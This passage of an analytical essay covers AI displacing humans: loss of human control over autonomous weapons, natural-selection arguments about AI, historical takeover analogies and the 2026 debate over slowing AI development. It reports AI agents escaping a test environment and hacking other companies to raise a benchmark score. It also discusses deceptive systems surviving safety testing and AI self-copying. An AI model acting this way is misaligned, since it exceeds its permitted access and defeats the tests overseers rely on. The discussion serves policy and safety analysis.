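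Large numbers of targets can also leave an operator too little time to decide. If 50 drones approach at once and she needs five seconds to check each one, she needs 250 seconds in total. Most of the drones may arrive before she gets to them, even if each decision is easy.

### Approve, veto or set the goal

Military writers describe human control by where a person stands in relation to a loop of decision and action. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, distinguishes three arrangements:

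- A human *in* the loop has to approve each action. For example, software aims a weapon, but a person decides when to fire.
- A human *on* the loop supervises and can step in. An air defence system might shoot at incoming rockets by itself but wait for a person's decision if it detects something as large as an aircraft.
- A human *out of* the loop sets the goal, and the machine decides what to attack in pursuing it.

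Zweibelson thought that the first arrangement was still the most common in 2023, and he expected people to dominate decisions on the battlefield for another decade or two. But he also expected faster weapons and swarms of drones to push people towards the other two, and wrote that operators were already "falling off the loop". His article takes its title from Musk's remark that human speech will sound like whale song to a fast enough machine. He presents it as a thought piece about the more distant future, so it is better read as a forecast than as evidence.

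People can lose control without anybody changing the rules. Suppose an air defence system gives its operator eight seconds to cancel a shot, and he needs five to understand what is on his screen. Then the enemy buys faster missiles, and the system has to fire within three seconds. The operator is still officially on the loop and still has a cancel button, but he can only guess whether to press it.

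Officers keep the right to approve each strike only as long as the army thinks their approval is worth the delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a machine picks 100 targets and gets two wrong. An officer who checks every target catches one of the mistakes, but five real targets escape while she is checking. If the army counts only enemy vehicles destroyed, she makes the results worse, like the doctor who spoils more X-ray readings than she corrects. But if the mistake she caught was a bus full of civilians, most people would think saving them was worth letting five lorries escape.

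The pressure to remove the human from the loop depends on how much the army cares about mistakes, and an army that is losing may care less. Kendall worried that adversaries might "turn the dial" on their AI, making it less careful about whether a target is a threat. An air force that kept its own AI careful would then be at a disadvantage.

### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, radio jamming has probably done more than slow human reactions to move decisions from people to machines. A pilot usually guides an attack drone by video, and a jammer near the target can cut the connection just before the drone arrives. Some drones therefore carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and flies the last stretch by itself. Both armies have also used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so the pilot can stay in control to the end.

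Drones that choose their own targets seem to be much rarer. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, from November 2026, reports activists as saying that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but are not widely used. Activists who oppose these weapons have little reason to understate their spread, so this is probably a fair picture, although it is not specific to Ukraine. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, includes Ukraine among the conflicts where weapons with some autonomy have raised concern, but notes that human oversight varies.

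People still do most of the rest of the work, including looking for targets, telling their own soldiers from the enemy's, planning routes around jammers, and launching and repairing the drones. An army that automated only the last few hundred metres of a flight would still need nearly all of these people. It might need fewer expert pilots, though, because steering through the final seconds is one of the hardest parts of their job.

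### Enhanced soldiers

Armed forces have also considered merging soldiers with machines. In 2018 DARPA started a programme called N3 to develop brain-computer interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery, for example to control drones. The implants in civilian trials require an operation that few healthy people would want. In 2022 one of the N3 teams, led from Rice University, reported using a magnetic signal to make genetically modified flies spread their wings in under a second. The biology is impressive, but soldiers can already receive orders that quickly through an earpiece.

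*Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a 2019 study for the US Army, judged four enhancements feasible by 2050: better eyesight, better hearing, muscles that a bodysuit could control with light, and a two-way link to the brain. In 2021 the British and German defence ministries published *Human Augmentation*, which argued that the winners of future wars will be those who best combine people and machines, rather than those with the most advanced technology. Kasparov had drawn much the same lesson when amateurs won the freestyle chess tournament, but it stopped being true in chess once the engines were strong enough.

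An interface could make a pilot somewhat faster. Suppose it detected her command before her hand moved, cutting her response time from 220 to 170 milliseconds. At a closing speed of 600 metres a second, the aircraft would close 102 metres before she responded, instead of 132. Swift would respond within 24 metres. The interface would cut Swift's 108-metre advantage by 30 metres, a little over a quarter. Most of the rest comes from the time her brain takes to see and decide. Engineers could close the remaining gap only by letting the machine respond for her, in which case she would no longer be flying the aircraft.

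Enhancement looks more useful on the ground than in the air. Machines are still bad at searching a house, calming a frightened family or carrying a wounded friend down the stairs. Better hearing or less fatigue would make a soldier better at all of these. Enhancement would delay his replacement by robots but not prevent it, unless it improved people as fast as engineers improve machines.

Zweibelson expects enhanced people working with machines to be the trend of the coming decades, but thinks biology sets a limit. He also imagines enhanced humans so capable that ordinary soldiers could no longer take part in their decisions. In that case, enhanced people would displace ordinary soldiers before machines did.

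Soldiers might also have little choice about enhancement. Erler and Müller point out that pressure to accept a risky device is a particular concern in the armed forces, where people must obey orders. They report that researchers have considered using brain interfaces to reduce pain and regulate fear in combat. Fear is sometimes a good reason not to attack, and an officer who could reduce a soldier's fear would remove one of the few ways soldiers can resist a bad order.

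Responsibility is another problem. Almost everyone has passing angry thoughts that they would never act on, and a drone that takes commands from a person's brain might fire on one. A trigger at least requires the person to move a finger first. Erler and Müller doubt that good design alone will solve this, and suggest that it may take new laws.

### Why armies keep people involved

Armies have their own reasons to keep a human in charge. Commanders want weapons that follow orders, and a highly capable drone is of little use to them if it may attack the wrong column. The crash rates from drone racing would be alarming in a weapon that has to fly over its own troops. In 2020, just after the 5–0 victory, Javorsek said that a perfect system would take about ten years to reach a combat fighter. He expected the AI to handle the dogfighting while the pilot became a kind of battle manager, directing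 several aircraft.

The speed argument applies less to battle managers, because they decide in minutes rather than milliseconds. But fewer managers are needed than pilots. If one manager directs five aircraft that each used to have a pilot, four out of five pilots have to find other work. AI may also learn to do the manager's job of weighing reports and choosing between plans.

Legal responsibility is a different kind of reason to keep a human in the loop, because a court cannot punish a drone and someone has to answer for what it does. Kendall argues that the people who build, test and use such machines remain responsible under the existing laws of war. Even if so, that doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. A general could be responsible for a thousand drones that she launched and had no further contact with, just as a company can be liable for a car whose brakes fail.

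The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a human in the loop. What counts as appropriate could change as the weapons get faster. The directive also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before anyone develops or uses them.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

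A treaty could set a firmer limit. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN-backed agreement, met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. The members instead agreed to spend two more years working out an "instrument" and left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

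About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

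Countries with the most to gain from autonomous weapons refused to give them up, and their refusal was enough to block an agreement, as the argument for displacement predicts. But LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to binding rules. Ukraine has as strong a reason as any country to want better drones, yet it was willing to consider limits, presumably if Russia faced the same ones. Competition puts a country at a disadvantage if it holds back alone, but that doesn't make every country unwilling to hold back together.

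A ban would also be hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a drone has a human in the loop can depend on its software, which an army could change after the inspection. Countries might find it easier to verify limits on things they can see, such as the number of drones one person may launch.

### De Garis's war over the machines

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected people to fight over whether to build superintelligent machines. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he calls these machines artilects, short for artificial intellects. The Cosmists want to build them and consider this almost a religious duty. The Terrans think artilects might exterminate humanity, and would kill to stop the Cosmists. De Garis forecast that the two sides would fight with late-21st-century weapons and that billions of people would die. joebot.xyz's *Countdown to Gigadeath*, a polemical but useful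 account of the book, quotes him as hoping that at least part of humanity will "go Cosmist" anyway.

His reasoning is less wild than it sounds. If the Terrans believe that artilects could kill everyone, even a terrible war may seem better to them than letting the Cosmists build them. The Terrans would also have to attack early, because they could not win once the Cosmists had artilects fighting for them. The Cosmists would know this and might attack first.

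But most people do not fit into either camp. Someone may want AI to cure her mother's cancer but not to run the world, and she would probably rather restrict it by law than fight a war over it. De Garis's scenario also requires armies to divide over this one question, but armies answer to governments, which have many other things to fight about. In Geneva, the United States and Russia were on the same side, though they agree on very little.

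The Terrans would also need to know when to attack. AI has improved unevenly, through thousands of small steps, and millions of people are unlikely to risk their lives over any one of them. If the machines arrive by 2030, as Vinge expected, the two sides may have no time to form. If the machines take until late in the century, as de Garis assumed, AI may already do much of the fighting by then, and the Terrans would have to rely on the same kind of machines they were fighting.

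## Neanderthals, conquests and small states: whether the more capable side displaces the other

Farmers replaced horses because tractors did the work more cheaply, and air forces may replace pilots because machines react faster. Some philosophers and AI researchers attribute such changes to natural selection, in which whatever is better at spreading crowds out whatever is worse. If they are right, machines could displace people without anybody intending it. But weaker groups have often survived encounters with stronger ones.

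### An economy with nobody in it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines uploaded minds that begin to outsource parts of their thinking. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to run its life. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves gradually lose out to those that don't. The result could be a rich and busy economy with no conscious beings left to enjoy the wealth. In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but love, jokes and music no longer help anyone compete, so selection leaves only those who do nothing but work.

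Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to rule out either outcome, though he doesn't predict them. He adds that winning would not make the winners worthier, since a plague that killed every mammal would also have proved fitter than its victims. He says the losers could run out of resources and die out, or they could live on without shrinking in number while their share of the world's wealth falls, as in the formula for human and machine capital.

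Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems that companies buy and use. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while switching off another would disrupt daily operations. The second is more likely to stay in use. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish because they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they have any intentions.

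### Lewontin's three conditions

Selection does not need genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and all three seem to hold for AI:

1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies train many different models, and customers adapt them to their own work.
2. Inheritance: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Engineers reuse code, training data and designs, and they can copy a finished model exactly.
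3. Unequal reproduction: some variants leave more copies than others. Companies run many copies of a popular model and withdraw an unpopular one.

If one variant leaves 1 + s copies for every copy its rival leaves, the ratio between them after t generations is

ratio = starting ratio × (1 + s)ᵗ

A variant that starts as one in a thousand and has a 10 percent advantage is in the majority after 73 generations. For humans, that would take about 1,800 years. If AI systems designed their own successors and replaced themselves every day, it would take about ten weeks. Hendrycks therefore expects selection to act on AI far faster than it has on animals.

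But AI meets the conditions in an unusual way. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that animals change mostly through small random mutations, while engineers change AI systems deliberately and sometimes redesign them from scratch. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, so AI systems do not have separate family lines as animals do. Most importantly, people decide which systems to copy.

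### Wolves, dogs and self-copying programs

Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a lot for predicting what the winners will be like. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from the ones that bit people. Lewontin's conditions hold as fully for these dogs as for wolves, but the results are very different. Boudry and Friederich admit that domesticated animals can still be dangerous, because some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could do the same with AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

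In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar line between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. An example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs soon appeared, although nobody had designed them. The newer Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code to produce offspring, and Müller and colleagues think it comes closer to an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disagrees because people chose the coding tests that decide which offspring survive.

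The two sides also disagree about how long breeders can stay in charge. Selecting cows for their milk doesn't affect whether farmers can control them, but companies select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, while companies now give AI agents access to email, bank accounts and other computers.

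Testing also has a weakness, which is that any deceptive systems left afterwards are ones that can pass the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 candidate systems are deceptive, and that engineers find and discard 90 of them. Deception falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent, which supports Boudry's claim that AI companies select against it. But if passing the test dishonestly brings a 10 percent advantage in each generation and the test never improves, deceptive systems are in the majority after 48 generations. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly argue that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to do so.

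Boudry accepts that some AI systems will probably go feral, but he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. He points out that computer viruses have not destroyed the world's computers and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In a footnote he acknowledges an exception, the large animals that human hunters wiped out in the Stone Age. He replies that people would have tame AI on their side against feral AI, whereas the mammoths had no intelligent allies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how close a system is to evolving by itself, which would at least give both sides a measurement to check.

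Domestication answers only part of the argument, though. Farmers had full control of their tractors, and tractors still displaced horses because farmers chose them. An obedient AI could displace a clerk in the same way. Even if people keep control of which machines spread, the clerk's job depends on whether the people choosing have a reason to keep her.

### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and vanished about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had arrived from Africa. The two groups had children together. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and different people carry different pieces of the Neanderthal genome.

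The traditional explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance is that modern humans were better at something, such as making tools, talking or cooperating with strangers. Others blame a changing climate or disease. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) show that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage.

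In a simplified version of their argument, Europe has room for 100 bands of people, and a band of modern humans arrives and replaces one of the Neanderthal bands. From time to time, a band dies out and another, chosen at random, splits in two to fill the gap. After a very long time, all the bands will descend from just one of the original 100. If neither kind is better at anything, the newcomers have a 1 in 100 chance of being that one.

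They will probably die out, but more modern humans keep arriving from Africa. After n separate arrivals, the chance that one of them has led to a complete takeover is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent at about 300 arrivals. If the Neanderthals die out, no others can arrive to replace them, because they have no population on another continent. The next table adds a small advantage or disadvantage.

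| How often a modern band fills a gap, compared with a Neanderthal band | Chance that one arrival leads to a takeover | Arrivals needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent more often | About 5 percent | About 60 |
| Equally often | 1 percent | About 300 |
| 5 percent less often | About 0.03 percent | More than 9,000 |

An advantage makes the takeover much faster, but even a slightly inferior group would win eventually if its members kept coming.

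Kolodny and Feldman offer their model as a baseline for testing other theories. They find that the evidence cannot rule it out, but this does not show that modern humans had no advantage. The larger numbers in Africa also need explaining. If modern humans were more numerous because they were better at finding food, then ability still contributed indirectly, but not if Africa simply had more good land.

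*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* argues that Neanderthals might have died out even if they had never competed with modern humans for territory. In a very small population, relatives have children together, mates are hard to find, and a few bad years can wipe out the group. This theory has to explain why Neanderthals had already survived in small groups for hundreds of thousands of years.

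More recent work considers absorption. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children there. The modern population was ten to a hundred times as large, so it could keep supplying immigrants. Suppose that immigrants make up 1 percent of the parents in each generation. After t generations, the community's Neanderthal ancestry is

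0.99ᵗ

It falls to half after 69 generations and to 5 percent after about 300 generations, or 7,500 years. This decline doesn't require either side to win a fight, and no generation would notice much change.

Still, none of the models requires a large gap in ability to explain why modern humans displaced Neanderthals. It happened because Neanderthals were few, migration ran mostly in one direction, and modern humans had no need to keep them as a separate people.

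The Neanderthals are also the closest historical example of a merger between two kinds of human. Some of their DNA still helps our immune systems work, but the Neanderthals themselves died out about 40,000 years ago. People who hope to merge with machines presumably want more of themselves to survive than a few useful traits.

### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he had destroyed the capital of the Aztec Empire, which ruled several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo uses these cases to dispute a common assumption about AI, that a group needs more power than everyone else combined before it can take over. He argues that a small group with a modest lead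 in technology and strategy can do it. He cautions that he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI. After reading more history, he says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion has not changed.

Historians have increasingly stressed how much help the Spaniards had from Indigenous allies, who made up about 98 percent of Cortés's army. If some 900 Spaniards took part in the final siege, that percentage implies about 44,000 allies. The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. When the Spaniards were driven out of the Aztec capital in 1520, hundreds of them were killed. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, which could have killed them but took them in.

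Smallpox reached the Aztec capital a few months later and killed the new emperor along with much of the population. Pizarro arrived in Peru just after two brothers had fought a civil war over the throne, which may have started because an epidemic killed their father. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall ranks disease and divisions among Indigenous peoples above Spanish steel weapons as causes of the conquest.

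Kokotajlo's argument partly holds up against this criticism. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades without winning, so the Spaniards must have added something. In Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized major trading ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years without help from disease, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. But he did not conquer any empires. His cannon were most useful near the sea, and Portugal never came close to ruling India.

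The technological gap helped the Spaniards, but division on the weaker side decided the outcome in Mexico and made Pizarro's task much easier in Peru. Without allies, the Spaniards would probably have died in Mexico. They ended up with most of the gains partly because ships kept bringing more Spaniards while epidemics kept killing their allies. The supply of people ran in one direction, as it had from Africa to Europe.

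What happened after the conquests depended on what Spain needed. The Tlaxcalans kept their own government and some privileges for generations because Spain still wanted their soldiers and settlers. Spain also had a reason to keep its new subjects alive, since it needed people to grow food and dig silver, though it often worked them to death. Millions of people still speak Nahuatl and Quechua, the languages of the Aztecs and Incas. Their ancestors lost nearly all their political relevance but remained economically relevant.

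### Why small states still exist

Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. If the argument for displacement applied to states, a stronger neighbour should have taken it over long ago.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied such cases in *State Death* (2007). She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) says that a state disappeared about every three years between 1816 and 1945, when the world had only a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. At the same rate per state, today's world would lose about one a year.

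Violent state deaths have become rare since 1945. One example is South Vietnam, which North Vietnam absorbed in 1975. Fazal also counts some occupations as state deaths, such as the American ones in Afghanistan and Iraq, though these left the borders in place. Voluntary unions like Germany's and voluntary break-ups like Czechoslovakia's have been far more common, according to a passage from Fazal's book quoted in *what's the difference? (2022)*.

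Weak states were able to survive after 1945 without closing the gap with strong ones. Fazal mainly credits a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then enforced. Leaders had also learned that wars usually began over land, and nuclear weapons made another great war unthinkable. Countries could also get through trade what they had once taken by force.

Allies can also protect small states. Iraq overran Kuwait within days in 1990, and Kuwait could not have freed itself alone. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqis out the next year. The coalition cared about oil as well as principle, but the norm against conquest gave dozens of countries a shared reason to act.

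Rivalry between strong states can endanger small states or protect them. States that lie between two rivals have historically been the most likely to die, since each rival fears that the other will take them first. Austria, Prussia and Russia responded to this fear by dividing Poland among themselves. During the Cold War, each superpower had reason to fear the other's response if it redrew a border, so they mostly fought over who governed the smaller states rather than annexing them.

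Keeping its borders protects a small state much less than it seems to. In 1956 the Soviet Union invaded Hungary and installed a friendlier government. Hungary kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations, but it could not choose its own policies.

The norm may also deserve less credit than Fazal gives it. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes a book by Lemke that covers unrecognised territories such as Somaliland as well as recognised states. Lemke finds that death rates after 1945 seem to have fallen more for those territories than for sovereign states, which is odd if the norm exists mainly to protect sovereign states. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a more direct challenge. Ukraine has lost territory but has survived as an independent state because of its own soldiers and its allies' weapons.

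Even among states destroyed by force after 1816, about half later came back, often because their people kept resisting. For small states, then, restraint among the strong has mattered more than the size of the gap in power, and that restraint has lasted because strong states stand to lose by breaking it.

### Rivals that can be copied

These records suggest that a gap in capability seldom decides the outcome by itself. But they all involve humans, who differ far less from one another in ability than they would from a superintelligence. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback, as the Spaniards did, and kept them out of most Mapuche land for more than two centuries. People could copy some of a machine's methods, but not its speed. Hendrycks notes that a mind running a million times faster than ours would have the equivalent of 11 days to think during each second of a conversation.

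An AI system could also be copied with only a file and more computers, whereas modern humans needed a whole continent to keep supplying migrants. If one attempt to displace people failed, the next could start almost at once. In the model with 100 bands, that would be like hundreds of arrivals in an afternoon.

Several things that protected weaker groups in the past would not protect humans from advanced machines. Spain needed the people it conquered to mine and farm, but machines would not need our food or labour. They would still need land and energy, so they would have a reason to take ours. Fear of nuclear war restrains governments because their own people would die, but a system with copies in many places might have less to fear. Neanderthals passed on some of their genes by having children with modern humans, which we could not do with machines.

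Division among the machines might help people. Bostrom thinks the less efficient side in a struggle could survive by joining the winning coalition, especially if advanced minds could prove that they would keep their promises forever. Small states have survived through alliances with weaker guarantees. But an alliance needs at least one machine that gains from human help, and even an essential ally can lose out. The Tlaxcalans were essential to Cortés's victory and still lost most of their power afterwards. Rival human groups might also each invite machines in to defeat the other, as the Tlaxcalans invited Cortés.

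The comparison may also be too gloomy. *Instrumental succession* argues that much speculation about AI wrongly assumes that machines will behave like evolved creatures. Engineers have at least some influence over the goals of AI systems, whereas the Aztecs had no influence over the desire for gold, land and glory that brought Cortés to Mexico.

Other species may be a better guide than other humans to a gap as large as the one between people and a superintelligence. People and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of the total weight of mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich. Cattle are numerous because people eat them. Gorillas survive in a few forests, partly because some people value them enough to pay for guards. Mammoths, which people neither farmed nor protected, died out. In all three cases, the animals' fate depended more on what people wanted than on anything the animals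 could do.

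## The 2026 proposals to slow AI: whether the race can be limited

Companies and governments still decide how fast to build AI, so displacement is inevitable only if they cannot hold back. Vinge thought they could not. He wrote in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also doubted that engineers could make superhuman machines safe by building rules into them, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

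### Two versions of the race

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when Vinge is right. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. The payoffs are invented, and each pair lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the name to the AI companies' situation.

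These payoffs leave out the danger that a machine built in a hurry escapes control, which could hurt both sides no matter who built it. Suppose this danger lowers each side's payoff by 3 units whenever at least one of them races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. But if A expects B to race, it still races, because −2 is better than −3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If p is the probability that B holds back, A should hold back when

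3p − 3(1 − p) > 2p − 2(1 − p)

which means p > ½. If the danger cost 6 units instead of 3, A would need only p > 20 percent. If it cost less than 2, racing would always be better, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Vinge's claim holds for a prisoner's dilemma, but the governments he described, which are in deadly fear, would be playing an assurance game. They may still race if they distrust each other, but each would rather keep a deal than break it if the others kept it too. Much of the disagreement in 2026 was about how large the danger is, and therefore which game the players are in.

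### What inspectors change

In an assurance game, inspectors can end the race simply by giving each side enough reason to trust the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it knew that B was holding back, so cheating must also have a consequence. Suppose that both sides agree to hold back, and that if inspectors catch one cheating, the other starts racing at once. The cheat then gets 1 instead of 5. If inspectors catch cheats with probability v, cheating brings

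5(1 − v) + 1v = 5 − 4v

which is less than 3 if v is above ½. The inspectors can miss a good deal, but they have to be quick. If they discover the cheating only after the cheat has an unbeatable lead, the other side's threat to start racing is worthless.

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. Rivals can therefore give up weapons they both want. But the treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. AI may also leave less time to respond to cheating, because AI, unlike a missile, can help design a better version of itself.

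### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety each team would give up in a race with more than two teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions hold a team back. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much they mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

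Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 1 and μ = 2, so that skill can add twice as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution.

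| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only their own | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everybody's | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Knowing each other's capability is dangerous for competing teams because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. Reducing enmity lowers the risk. If five teams that know nothing about each other's capability halve their enmity, the risk falls from 60 to 20 percent.

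There are exceptions. If skill matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 10) and the teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because then only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

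A legal limit on AI capability needs a common way to measure it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on how well a model predicts text, according to InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026). But publishing the scores could show a nervous leader how close its rivals are. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting whether a company has kept to its limits without saying how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team chooses its safety level alone, and note that agreements could make a very dangerous race safer.

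### One authority over everyone

The extreme remedy is to put the whole world under a single authority, so that no rivals are left to race. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world with one decision-making authority at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. This singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence. It could end arms races and stop natural selection from favouring minds that do nothing but work. It might interfere little in people's lives, and could leave almost everything except dangerous weapons and AI projects to local governments.

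Even so, a singleton would need far more power than it used. To stop every dangerous project, it would have to be able to overrule any government, and nobody could overrule it if it turned cruel. Bostrom points out that a badly run country today may lose its people to emigration, lose a war or learn from a more successful neighbour. A singleton would have no neighbours, and surveillance and mind control might keep it in power forever.

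As an invented example, suppose any government has a one in five chance of being cruel. In a world of 200 independent states, about 40 would be cruel, and some of their people could flee. Under a singleton, there would be a one in five chance that everybody lives under a cruel government, perhaps permanently.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. Building one could start the war it was meant to prevent. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) warns of a catastrophic conflict between those who have an AI singleton and those still trying to develop one. If a treaty covered only the largest AI projects, its members could leave if its officials abused their power. That would make the treaty less dangerous than a singleton, but it would also give less protection against a member that wanted to race.

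### From a letter to a delay

The year's first proposals were cautious. In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if well-funded companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

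A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask for the pause itself. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text.

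In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that companies must slow down. He thought the idea had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Since then AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

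1. AI companies give independent evaluators lasting access to their work, much like employees, to check whether they keep their safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

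Anthropic immediately committed to using evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping AI systems from the public does little to slow the race if those systems can help build their successors inside the company.

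President Trump refused to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". That remark makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma, where the winner keeps the prize and nobody loses control of it. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. This reaction is understandable, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and his plan could look to Beijing like a request to stay behind. He can reply that a secure lead allows American companies to slow down safely, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, leaders who are further ahead do take more precautions.

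### Washington and Beijing

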